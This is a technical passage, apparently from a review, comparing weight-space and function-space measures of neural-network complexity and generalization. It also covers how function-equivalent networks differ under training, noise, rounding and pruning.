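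Many studies of trained networks compare a weight measure only with test performance. Zhang and Louis compare path norms and other weight measures with test error. They also compute a function-space bound, but from a Gaussian process rather than from the trained networks. Mason-Williams and colleagues compare sharpness with accuracy and calibration, but don't measure how simple the function is. Such studies can show that a weight measure predicts test performance badly, but not that it disagrees with a function-space measure, because a simple function may also generalize badly.

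The best-known comparison of this kind is *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Cheng and colleagues report that two measures combining sharpness with a weight norm scored 0.360 and 0.398, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the generalization gap and 0 means no relationship. A measure that scores 0.36 puts about 68% of pairs of networks in the right order. Removing the norm made little difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues' 2023 results on adaptive sharpness, mentioned earlier, were also discouraging.

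### Counting contradictions

Cheng and colleagues suspected that merging sharpness and complexity into one number loses information. They keep the two apart and count how often they jointly predict the wrong order:

1. Take two trained networks. If one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, predict that it has the smaller generalization gap.
2. If one network has lower sharpness but higher complexity, make no prediction and leave the pair out.
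3. Divide the number of wrong predictions by the number of predictions. The result is the Pareto contradiction rate.

Suppose networks P, Q and R have sharpness 1, 2 and 3, complexity 1, 3 and 2, and gaps of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.40. P is lowest on both measures, so it should have a smaller gap than Q and R. This is true for Q but not for R. Q and R can't be compared because the two measures order them differently, so one of the two predictions is wrong and the error rate is 50%. Measures unrelated to the gap would average about the same error rate. A much higher rate means the measures tend to rank networks in the reverse order of their gaps.

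For each combination of architecture, dataset and optimizer, they trained 48 to 60 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum, and kept the 24 to 58 whose training loss was at most 0.01. Their sharpness measures use an adaptive Hessian, which multiplies each second derivative by the sizes of the two weights involved, so rescaling the weights doesn't affect the measures. They also measured sharpness at a larger scale by adding random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size, and recording the average rise in loss.

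The table covers ResNet18 and VGG13, each with and without batch normalization, trained with SGD on CIFAR-10. The "alone" column uses all pairs of networks and a single measure.

| Complexity measure | Alone | With Hessian trace | With large-scale trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 39.4% | 65.6% | 29.9% |
| Path norm | 47.2% | 70.1% | 36.8% |
| Product of layers' largest singular values | 43.2% | 66.8% | 28.2% |
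| Function norm | 12.0% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

The contrast between 65.6% and 4.1% makes the weight norm look worse than it is. The Hessian trace alone contradicts the gap on 68.9% of pairs, which accounts for much of the 65.6%. The weight norm alone does better than chance, but much worse than the function norm. The two rates also cover different pairs of networks, because each combination of measures produces a different set of predictions.

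### How often the two norms disagree

The rates for single measures also limit how often two measures disagree. Ties aside, two norms order a pair differently exactly when one contradicts the gap and the other doesn't. If the weight norm contradicts it on 39.4% of pairs and the function norm on 12.0%, they disagree on at least 27.4% of pairs (the difference) and at most 51.4% (the sum). The next table gives these bounds for single architectures. The vision transformers used AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, and the other networks used SGD.

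| Networks | Weight norm contradicts gap | Function norm contradicts gap | Norms disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.0% | 25.7% | 12–40% |
| VGG13 | 18.2% | 24.1% | 6–42% |
| WideResNet | 11.2% | 10.9% | 0–22% |
| Vision transformer | 13.0% | 12.0% | 1–25% |
| ResNet18, no normalization | 36.4% | 16.2% | 20–53% |
| VGG13, no normalization | 46.7% | 13.1% | 34–60% |
| WideResNet, no normalization | 41.9% | 29.1% | 13–71% |
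| Vision transformer, no normalization | 54.0% | 17.2% | 37–71% |

The weight norm does about as well as the function norm, or better, in all four architectures with normalization layers, but much worse in those without them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay may keep weight scales balanced, which would make the weight norm more informative.

That can't be the whole explanation for networks with batch normalization, where the size of most weights has no effect on the function. The weight norm may predict the gap there because it depends on how the network was trained. For example, stronger weight decay leaves smaller weights and often improves generalization.

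No combination of measures works well for the WideResNet without normalization. Combining the Hessian trace with the function norm gives the lowest contradiction rate, 27.7%, while combinations with the weight norm range from 40% to 54%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether this architecture needs better measurements or a factor other than sharpness and complexity.

The function norm's advantage also depends on the optimizer. For the normalized ResNet18 trained with AdamW, the rate with the Hessian trace was 44.1% for the function norm and 28.9% for the weight norm. With the large-scale trace, the order changed again, to 3.6% for the function norm and 10.1% for the weight norm.

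The Hessian trace and the function norm come closest to ranking networks in opposite orders. By the same calculation, they rank 57% to 81% of pairs in opposite orders in the pool of four architectures. The figure is at least 73% for the normalized vision transformer, where the trace ranks 84.8% of pairs in the opposite order to the gap.

### Output size is not shape

Cheng and colleagues derive the function norm, the overall size of a network's logits, from the penalty in PAC-Bayes bounds. This penalty grows with the divergence between a distribution over trained networks and one chosen beforehand. Converting both distributions from weights to outputs cannot increase the divergence, because it removes differences between weights that give the same outputs. If both output distributions are Gaussian with the same spread, and the one chosen beforehand is centred on zero, the divergence is proportional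 to the squared function norm.

The function norm doesn't measure how the outputs vary from one input to the next. The two earlier classifiers that label 16 points on a line have the same function norm if both give the winning class a lead of 5 at every point, even though one alternates at every point and the other changes label only four times.

Output size could predict the generalization gap for a reason unrelated to simplicity. Cheng and colleagues define the gap using the loss, and confident mistakes have a high loss. Suppose a network fits its training data almost perfectly but misclassifies 10% of test images, each time giving the wrong class a logit 5 higher than the correct class. These mistakes add about 0.5 to the test loss. Doubling all the logits raises this to about 1.0 and doubles the function norm, but doesn't change the predicted labels. Ranking networks by their test error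 instead of their loss would show how much of the result depends on this effect.

Confidence may also explain why the Hessian trace gives nearly the reverse order. The table compares two values of w in a model with one weight, w. On a single training example, the model's logits are w for the correct class and 0 for the other.

| Quantity | w = 2 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
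| Function norm | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Half the adaptive Hessian trace | 0.21 | 0.0023 |
| Large-scale trace | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The cross-entropy loss is nearly flat once the model is confident, so the second model is about 90 times flatter even though its function norm is five times as large. The large-scale trace, which approaches half the Hessian trace as the noise gets smaller, doesn't have this problem. At both values of w, noise half the size of the weight flips the weight's sign about 2% of the time, and a confident model then has a very high loss.

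This fits the finding that the size of the noise matters much more than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue. For VGG13 without normalization, the weight norm's contradiction rate was 61.0% with the Hessian trace and 59.0% with the top eigenvalue, but 3.0% with the large-scale trace, slightly below the function norm's 3.4% with the same measure.

### Regularized networks that end up sharper

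Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether methods that improve generalization also lead to flatter minima. They trained image classifiers with weight decay, with data augmentation (random crops and rotations), and with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). For each of ten random seeds, every method started from the same weights and used the same data order.

The next table gives their averages for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap between the two. Calibration error is the average difference between the network's confidence and its accuracy. Relative flatness, despite its name, is higher for sharper minima.

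| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.174 | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.096 | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 0.077 | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 0.014 | 5.6 | 4,971 |

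The sharpest networks were also the most accurate and the best calibrated. They performed better on corrupted images, and those trained from different seeds assigned the same labels more often. The lopsided weights that Dinh and colleagues constructed can't explain this result, because rescaling whole layers doesn't change either sharpness measure.

The pattern has exceptions. Weight decay alone made the minimum sharper with almost no gain in accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while slightly lowering the Fisher-Rao norm. On CIFAR-10, SAM with a very small radius gave flatter minima than the baseline and slightly better accuracy.

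Differences in confidence could also produce much of the pattern. The Fisher-Rao norm depends on the product of the loss gradient and the weights. In the one-weight model, the size of that product falls from 0.24 to 0.00045 as w rises from 2 to 10, so a less confident network looks sharper. The very high values in the table come from the networks that did not quite fit their training data.

Varying the radius of SAM suggests the same. At a radius of 0.25, training accuracy was 93.3%, test accuracy 83.5% and the Fisher-Rao norm 8.7. At 0.5, training accuracy fell to 64.5% and test accuracy to 62.9%, while the Fisher-Rao norm rose to 14.8. Less extreme logits may cause both better calibration and greater sharpness. Comparing networks with equal training loss would help separate the two.

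Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret the sharper minima as a sign of more complex functions, but they did not measure the complexity of the image classifiers' functions and acknowledge having no formal definition of complexity. Their evidence comes from changing the training data.

In one experiment, small networks separated 100 points on two concentric circles. Moving the inner circle closer to the outer one increased both sharpness measures, although every network classified all training and test points correctly. This shows that a network can reach a sharp minimum without memorizing. A narrower gap between the classes requires a steeper function for the same difference in output, so the task became more complex in that sense. But the narrower gap also leaves the points closer to the boundary, where outputs tend to be less confident.

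In another experiment, they replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones and measured sharpness on the original labels. With 20% random labels, the Fisher-Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 108. This is weak evidence about sharpness, because a network that has memorized wrong labels has a high loss on the correct ones and isn't near a minimum of that loss. Relative flatness is better evidence because it uses the last layer's Hessian, which doesn't depend on the labels. It rose only from 34 to 47, even when all training labels were random.

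### Path norms that change with the learning rate

Zhang and Louis made small changes to the training of ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, using between 100 and 50,000 images. Switching from SGD to Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 reduced the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought it back to between 100,000 and a million. As the training set grew, the path norm fell steadily with SGD, rose and fell with Adam at the higher learning rate, and dropped by four orders of magnitude with Adam at the lower one. The test error followed a similar curve in all three setups.

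Random labels are a useful test because a network that memorizes them must compute a complicated function. On 10,000 images sorted into two classes, SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 gave path norms between 10,000 and 100,000, which fell as the share of random labels rose. With a learning rate of 0.1, the path norms started near zero and rose with that share. Changing Adam's learning rate also reversed the trend. The learning rate, which has little effect on test error, therefore affects whether the path norm ranks memorizing networks as simpler or more complex.

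A measure can also be stable across training settings but uninformative about test error. One PAC-Bayes measure combines size with flatness by dividing the weight norm by the amount of random noise the weights can tolerate. It varied less with the training settings than the path norm did, but its values were nearly the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' test errors on these datasets were very different.

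Zhang and Louis quantified instability by comparing training runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculating the typical factor by which each measure differed between them. The runs covered two datasets, three architectures, seven learning rates, two optimizers and two stopping rules.

| Measure | Typical factor between runs |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
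| Weight norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialization | 4.1 |
| Product of layers' largest singular values | about 10²⁸ |

The last figure is so large because differences multiply across layers. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 the factor was about 10²³, which a threefold difference in each of 50 layers is enough to produce. The factor for parameter count is always 1 because each comparison is between networks with the same architecture.

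### Two training schedules that give the same function

Networks with equal test error may compute different functions, so these swings don't prove that the weights changed while the function stayed the same. Zhang and Louis also prove that this can happen throughout training. They consider scale-invariant networks, for which f(cθ) = f(θ) for every c > 0. Normalizing the output of every trained layer gives a network this property almost exactly.

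The simplest case is gradient descent without momentum, with learning rate η and weight decay λ:

1. Each step shrinks the weights by a factor ρ = 1 − ηλ and subtracts the gradient, so θ_t = ρθ_{t−1} − η∇L(θ_{t−1}).
2. Multiplying the weights by c leaves the loss the same but divides its gradient by c, because a step has to be c times as long to have the same effect.
3. Define larger weights φ_t = θ_t/ρ^t. Dividing the equation in step 1 by ρ^t gives φ_t = φ_{t−1} − (η/ρ^t)∇L(θ_{t−1}).
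4. By step 2, ∇L(θ_{t−1}) = ∇L(φ_{t−1})/ρ^(t−1).
5. Substituting this into step 3 gives φ_t = φ_{t−1} − (η/ρ^(2t−1))∇L(φ_{t−1}).

The last equation is gradient descent with no weight decay and a learning rate that grows by a factor of 1/ρ² at every step. Since φ_t is a positive multiple of θ_t, the two runs produce the same function after every step. The full theorem covers SGD with momentum and a family of schedules in which the weight decay also changes over time.

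With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the second run's weights are 148 times as large as the first run's after 100,000 steps, so its network is far more complex by weight norm. But its ordinary Hessian trace is 22,000 times smaller, which makes it far simpler by sharpness. Adaptive sharpness and the function norm are the same for both runs.

Zhang and Louis tested growing learning rates on MNIST with a fully connected network that had normalized hidden layers and a fixed output layer. Faster growth raised the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to most networks, because they also train their output layer, whose scale affects the function. The theorem also doesn't show that the differences between Adam and SGD on ResNet-50 arose this way.

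### What reverses the order

One cause is scale drift, in which the weights keep growing or shrinking after the predictions have settled. In a ResNet-50 trained with Adam, training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 114, but the path norm kept rising, from about 0.01 early in training to about 1. With SGD, accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 27, and the path norm slowly declined from about 500. Growth in layers that feed normalization affects only parameter-space measures, while growth in the output layer also raises the function norm.

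Unequal layer scales are another cause in networks without normalization. Weight decay gradually equalizes the norms of a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and weight decay of λ = 0.0005, the difference between their squared norms halves about every 6,900 steps, or 18 epochs of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. With a tenth of the weight decay, halving takes about 180 epochs. The weight norms of the networks being compared can therefore partly reflect how far this balancing has progressed.

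Optimizer bias can reverse a trend even when each function has only one weight setting, as in linear regression. Zhang and Louis cite their earlier analysis of regression with more weights than examples, where many solutions fit the data. Suppose training picks the solution with the smallest ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values. For 1 < p ≤ 2, another norm ℓr changes steadily with the amount of data if r < 2(p − 1), and levels off if r > 2(p − 1). The ℓ1 norm therefore keeps changing when p = 2 but levels off when p = 1.2. The optimizers find different functions here, so a function-space measure could change too.

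Pooling different groups of networks can create or hide a reversal. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter minima went with smaller gaps among networks trained without regularization, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. They warn that combining such groups can produce a trend opposite to the one within each group, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

Pooling also affected the comparison by Cheng and colleagues. Their results for single architectures and for the whole pool of 152 networks let us separate pairs of networks within an architecture from pairs that cross architectures. The weight norm ordered about 31% of the pairs within an architecture and 42% of the pairs across architectures differently from the gap. For the function norm, the figures were about 19% and 10%. Pooling therefore made the weight norm look worse and the function norm look better. In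 another pool, which contained only networks with batch normalization but covered two datasets, the two norms did almost equally well, at 15.9% and 16.2%.

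## Do networks that compute the same function behave the same?

Two networks that compute the same function behave the same as long as their weights stay fixed. Further training, rounding and pruning change the weights, so after any of these the two networks can compute different functions.

### One step of training

Suppose that a ReLU unit has incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, and that we rescale it to αw and a/α. The function and the loss stay the same, but the gradients do not. By the chain rule, the gradient for the incoming weight becomes g_w/α and the gradient for the outgoing weight becomes αg_a, where g_w and g_a are the original gradients. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives:

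- incoming weight: αw − ηg_w/α = α(w − (η/α²)g_w)
- outgoing weight: a/α − ηαg_a = (a − ηα²g_a)/α

The factors outside the brackets are the original rescaling, which doesn't affect the function. The step therefore has the same effect as training the original unit with a learning rate of η/α² for its incoming weight and ηα² for its outgoing weight. If α = 10, the second rate is 10,000 times the first.

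The table shows how one step changes the ramp. The training example is x = 1 with a target of 2, the loss is half the squared error, and η = 0.1.

| Quantity | a = w = 1 | a = 0.1, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients for w and a | −1 and −1 | −0.1 and −10 |
| New w and a | 1.1 and 1.1 | 10.01 and 1.1 |
| Slope after the step | 1.21 | 11.01 |
| Loss after the step (0.5 before) | 0.31 | 40.6 |

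A smaller learning rate prevents the overshoot, but the networks can still learn different functions. Suppose a network has two inputs and two ReLU units, one per input, and all its weights are 1. It computes x₁ + x₂ for positive inputs. If we train it with very small steps to output 4 at (1, 1), it learns 2x₁ + 2x₂. If the first unit instead starts with weights of 10 and 0.1, the initial function is the same, but the final one is 2.96x₁ + 1.04x₂. Both networks fit the training example, but at (1, 0) the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 2.96.

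### Optimizers that ignore rescaling

*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) introduced an optimizer that avoids this problem. It divides each weight's gradient by a sum over all the paths through that weight, where each path contributes the squared product of its other weights.

In the ramp, the divisor is a² for w and w² for a. At a = 0.1 and w = 10, one step raises w by 0.1 × 0.1/0.01 = 1 and a by 0.1 × 10/100 = 0.01. The new slope is 11 × 0.11 = 1.21, the same as for the balanced weights. In general, rescaling a unit by α divides the gradient of an incoming weight by α and its divisor by α², so the step is multiplied by α, as is the weight itself.

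Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on four image datasets. To unbalance the starting weights, they drew hidden units at random 2,000 times and rescaled each one by ten times a random factor. From this start, many of the errors for SGD and AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, were too large to fit on the plots. Path-SGD produced identical curves from balanced and unbalanced weights. From balanced weights, it often learned faster than the other two methods, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, although SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100. With batches of 100 images, computing the divisors adds about 1% to the running time.

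Path-SGD is not invariant to every change that preserves the network's function. Splitting the balanced ramp unit into two units whose weights are all 1/√2 halves each divisor, so the slope after one step is 1.44 instead of 1.21. Plain gradient descent gives 1.21 with or without the split.

Another approach keeps the usual optimizer but rescales the network before training. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) consider how fast gradient descent changes the product of the weights along each path. The ramp has one such product, aw, and its speed is proportional to a² + w², which is 2 for the balanced weights and 100.01 for the lopsided ones. With many paths, these speeds form a matrix, and the method chooses the rescaling that brings this matrix closest to a multiple of the identity. ResNet18 has about 10⁵³ paths, so the method never constructs the full matrix.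 On CIFAR-10, a network rescaled in this way reached the baseline's accuracy in two-thirds as many epochs. Both networks computed the same function before training, so no measure of that function could have predicted the difference.

### When the weight norm sets the learning rate

*Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) puts Path-SGD and batch normalization in a single framework. Multiplying the weights that feed a normalized layer by c leaves the function the same but changes how the network trains. It divides the gradient of those weights by c and makes the weight vector c times as long, so a step changes the direction of the weights by an amount proportional to η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) credits Hoffer and colleagues (2018) with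 this formula for the effective learning rate.

If the weights and their gradient both have length 1 and η = 0.1, one step turns the weights by 5.7 degrees. If the weights are ten times as long, one step at the same learning rate turns them by only 0.06 degrees. Zhang and Louis's two equivalent training schedules left one network with weights 148 times as large as the other's. If someone then trained both at the same learning rate, the network with the larger weights would learn about 22,000 times more slowly.

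The norm also changes during training. Lengthening the weights doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to them, as *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (2025) notes. A step of length s therefore adds s² to the squared norm r², while weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλr². The two balance when

s/r = √(2ηλ).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step at this balance turns the weights by about 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees, whatever their original size. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that weight decay brings all normalized layers to the same ratio of gradient to weight, so they learn at equal rates. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) points out that quadrupling the learning rate only doubles the effective learning rate, which grows with the square root.

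The balance is only approximate. In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) solved a normalized regression model exactly and found that, with a constant learning rate and weight decay, the model cannot stay at the balance point and instead repeatedly moves away and returns. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) links loss spikes to the combination of normalization and weight decay. In its experiments, weight decay shrank the layers that feed normalization much more than the output layer, and smaller weights in those layers make the effective steps larger.

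Van Laarhoven argued in 2017 that weight decay in networks with batch or weight normalization controls the learning rate and does not act as a regularizer. On this view, a small weight norm in the normalized layers means that the network learns quickly, but does not indicate whether its function is simple.

### Losing the ability to learn

Growing norms can also make it harder for a network to learn new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. Without weight decay, every training step increases the norm of a normalized layer's weights. If the norm grows from 1 to 10, the effective learning rate falls by a factor of 100. Dividing the weights by 10 restores the rate and leaves the function unchanged.

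This remedy doesn't carry over to networks without normalization, where larger weights tend to make the gradients larger. Two networks with equal norms can also differ in what they can learn. Suppose all training inputs are positive, and we add a spare unit with an outgoing weight of zero to the ramp network. The network still computes the ramp, and its weight norm is the same whether the unit is relu(x − 1) or relu(−x − 1). With relu(x − 1), training can raise the outgoing weight and add a bend at x = 1. But relu(−x − 1) never activates on the training inputs, so all its gradients are zero and it cannot learn.

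### Which solutions fix the hidden representation?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed how noise affects equivalent networks. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute W₂W₁x, and described all the weights that minimize the squared error on the training data. They distinguish four classes of solution, where "size" means the sum of squared entries:

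| Class | What it minimizes besides training error | Similarities between hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall matrix W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Unique |

The last column refers to the inner products between the hidden activations for each pair of training inputs. Rotating the activations doesn't change these inner products, so the activations themselves are never unique.

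In one example, the network had to learn the positions of items in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found a general linear solution in which the hidden activations, plotted as points, form a picture of an elephant. Its outputs are correct, but the similarities between its activations do not reflect the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, items that are close in the hierarchy always have similar activations. In the minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarities reflect both the hierarchy and the inputs.

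Random noise added to the inputs raises the expected loss by an amount proportional to the size of W₂W₁. Only the product matters, so every least-squares solution is equally robust, however strange its hidden activations. Noise in the weights has a different effect. Noise in W₁ passes through W₂, and noise in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the expected loss rises in proportion to

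‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where the columns of X are the training inputs. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this sum, so the most robust weights must have the unique similarities.

In the linear network f(x) = awx, all pairs of weights with aw = 1 compute the same function, so noise in the input at x = 1 affects them equally. Noise in the weights does not. At the same input, adding independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each weight gives an average loss, defined as half the squared error, of 0.010 at a = w = 1 and 0.50 at a = 0.1 and w = 10.

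Braun and colleagues also prove that even the solutions with the lowest possible error on a new dataset can have almost arbitrary similarities between their hidden representations. They suggest that different networks may develop similar representations because training favours weights that tolerate noise, for example through penalties on the weight norm. *Learning the identity* (2026) found that training does favour particular solutions, with SGD reaching characteristic ones from different starting weights. Individual layers were often far from the identity even when the whole network had to copy its input.

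### Noise in ReLU networks

Braun and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST. They were able to reshape one network's activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set. This preserves only the labels, so they also tested four changes that preserve the outputs on the data exactly:

- **Rescaling units** made the network more sensitive to noise in the weights.
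- **Adding units with zero outgoing weights** did too. Noise makes those outgoing weights nonzero, so the added units start to affect the output.
- **Duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights** had a smaller effect, because the noise in the copies partly averages out.
- **Changing input weights in directions that never occur in the data** had no effect under weight noise, but it was the only change that made the network more sensitive to input noise.

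The last change alters the outputs for inputs unlike the training data, and noise produces such inputs. The other three changes preserve the function on every input, so they cannot change the response to input noise. With almost no noise of either kind, all versions had the same test error.

### Rounding and pruning

Quantization also adds small errors to the weights. Suppose three units have incoming weights of 1, 0.6 and −0.4, and we round them to 15 evenly spaced values between plus and minus the largest weight. The spacing is 0.14, and the weights become 1, 0.57 and −0.43. If we rescale the first unit by 10 before rounding, the largest weight is 10 and the spacing is 1.43. The other two weights then round to zero, so two equivalent networks become very different.

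A separate grid for each unit would remove this problem. Some methods instead change the weights before rounding. Karasan (2026) describes in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* how QuaRot and SpinQuant insert rotations into a transformer and absorb them into the neighbouring weights, so the function stays the same at full precision. A rotation can spread one large value over several coordinates, for example by turning (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which halves the range the grid has to cover.

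Pruning by size has the same weakness. Deleting the smallest of the three weights removes −0.4. If we first rescale that unit by 10, its weight becomes −4 and pruning removes 0.6 instead. Ranking weights by the size of weight times gradient avoids this, because rescaling multiplies one factor by α and divides the other by α. However, this ranking may not select the best weights to delete.

### The same picture from two networks

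*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output at every pixel. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing which ones to use as parents. Kumar and colleagues trained the other, which had the same architecture, from random weights with SGD to copy the picture.

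They also plotted each hidden unit's activation as a picture. Left-right symmetry appears early in the Picbreeder network and persists through the layers, but in the SGD network it appears only at the output, after 12 layers of disorganized patterns. Changing certain single weights in the Picbreeder network opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, while changing any single weight in the SGD network distorts the picture without producing a recognizable change of this kind.

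Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle the same regularity, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation and distinguish it from compression, since the shortest encoding of the skull might have no separate control for the mouth.

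One objection is that the SGD network might look orderly in a different coordinate system. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the main directions of variation in the activations and by moving the weights in random directions, and the contrast remained. Other limits are harder to remove:

- The comparison covers a few small networks that each draw one picture, and people have to judge which changes look meaningful.
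- The published examples are selected weight changes, though the full set is public.
- The evidence for large language models is indirect. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils and pens correctly but not chickens and ducks. This is an error in its outputs, so it doesn't show that two models with the same function differ inside.

Networks with similar accuracy can still compute different functions, so comparing them doesn't show whether networks that compute the same function behave the same. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found lasting differences in hidden activations between networks with matched accuracy but different training histories. However, those networks also disagreed on 3% of their predictions.

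### Does the internal structure affect forgetting?

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether internal structure affects later learning. They built a network by hand to compute |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x), and trained others of the same architecture to fit |x| between −1 and 1. They then trained each network on non-negative inputs only, changing the target slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measured the error on negative inputs.

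The hand-built network forgot much less. It combines both sides into |x| early on, so changing a later weight changes both slopes together. But this worked well only when the target slope changed in small steps. The advantage disappeared when the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't fit the network's structure.

Results for the Picbreeder pictures were similar. The Picbreeder networks forgot less than SGD networks on four tasks that suited their structure, such as opening the skull's mouth. When the task was to paint an X on one side of the skull, every network forgot a lot. Most of the targets for the four suitable tasks came from changing a weight in the Picbreeder network, which could favour that network, so Lehman and Stanley made two new targets with an image-editing model. The Picbreeder network still ended up forgetting less, but its advantage in pixel error took 26 to 67 training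 cycles to appear.

Two more experiments changed the internal structure directly. In the first, adding spare units with outgoing weights near zero left the initial picture unchanged but increased forgetting, and adding more units increased it further. In the second, a penalty during initial training encouraged an SGD network to represent the left and right sides of a butterfly alike. This cut later forgetting by 47%, while encouraging the wrong symmetry made forgetting worse. These results are stronger evidence that internal structure matters than the skull comparison is, but they cover only small networks, and the penalty requires knowing the right symmetry in advance. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a more general penalty, which encourages hidden activations that a second network can compress.

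### Measurements that change when the function does not

Researchers also measure hidden activations to draw conclusions about a model. Karasan tested one such method, parallel analysis, which estimates how many independent patterns the activations contain. It finds the main directions of variation, then shuffles each coordinate separately to remove the correlations between them. It keeps the leading directions that have more variance than the shuffled data produce.

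The result depends on the coordinate system. Suppose all the variation lies along one direction, with variance 2. If that direction is the first coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the variance at 2, so the method finds no pattern. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the two coordinates each have variance 1 and are perfectly correlated. Shuffling then lowers the largest variance to about 1 if there are many data points, so the method finds one pattern.

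Karasan applied function-preserving rotations to five language models with about 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using three question-answering datasets. The measurements were inputs to a classifier that decides whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The table gives medians over 75 comparisons, except in the last row, which gives the maximum.

| Measurement | Change under rotation |
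|---|---|
| Number of patterns | Different for 79% of passages |
| Decision about the passage | Different for 26% of passages |
| Ranking of a passage with evidence and one without | Reversed for 10% of questions |
| Two scores based on inner products | At most 0.00000005 |

The first figure makes the effect look larger than it was. The median change was 2 patterns, compared with the 39 that the original models typically had. The changes still affected decisions, and random shuffling doesn't explain them, because repeating the analysis with a new random seed but no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. In another test, Karasan only centred the activations, so their variances along the main directions stayed the same under rotation. The number of patterns still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages.

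The two inner-product scores also recognized passages with evidence about as well as parallel analysis did. Their median AUROCs were 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for parallel analysis, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study covers small models and only a few rotations, but one rotation that changes the result is enough to show that the measurement is not a property of the function.

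### A network together with a procedure

A measure that depends on the weights can still be accurate if it describes how a particular procedure will change them. Klabunde and colleagues describe a related dispute over how to compare hidden activations. Some researchers wanted to ignore every invertible linear change to the activations, because the next layer can undo it. Others objected that such changes affect training, and proposed ignoring only rotations and reflections, which don't affect plain gradient descent.

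The next table applies this reasoning to weight measures. The last column gives one measure that changes under the same operations that change the procedure's effect.

| Procedure | Does rescaling a ReLU unit matter? | Does rotating the activations between linear layers matter? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Yes | No | Norm of the gradient |
| Equal Gaussian noise on all weights | Yes | No | Hessian trace |
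| Path-SGD | No | Yes | Path norm |
| Rounding on one grid per layer | Yes | Yes | Largest weight in each layer |

A measure must match the procedure in this way, but it must also predict the effect well, and a measure can change in the right cases and still predict badly. The Hessian trace meets both requirements when the noise is small. For f(x) = awx, the trace is fifty times larger for the lopsided weights than for the balanced ones. This difference is meaningless as a comparison of functions, but it correctly predicts that noise in the weights does about 50 times as much damage to the lopsided network.
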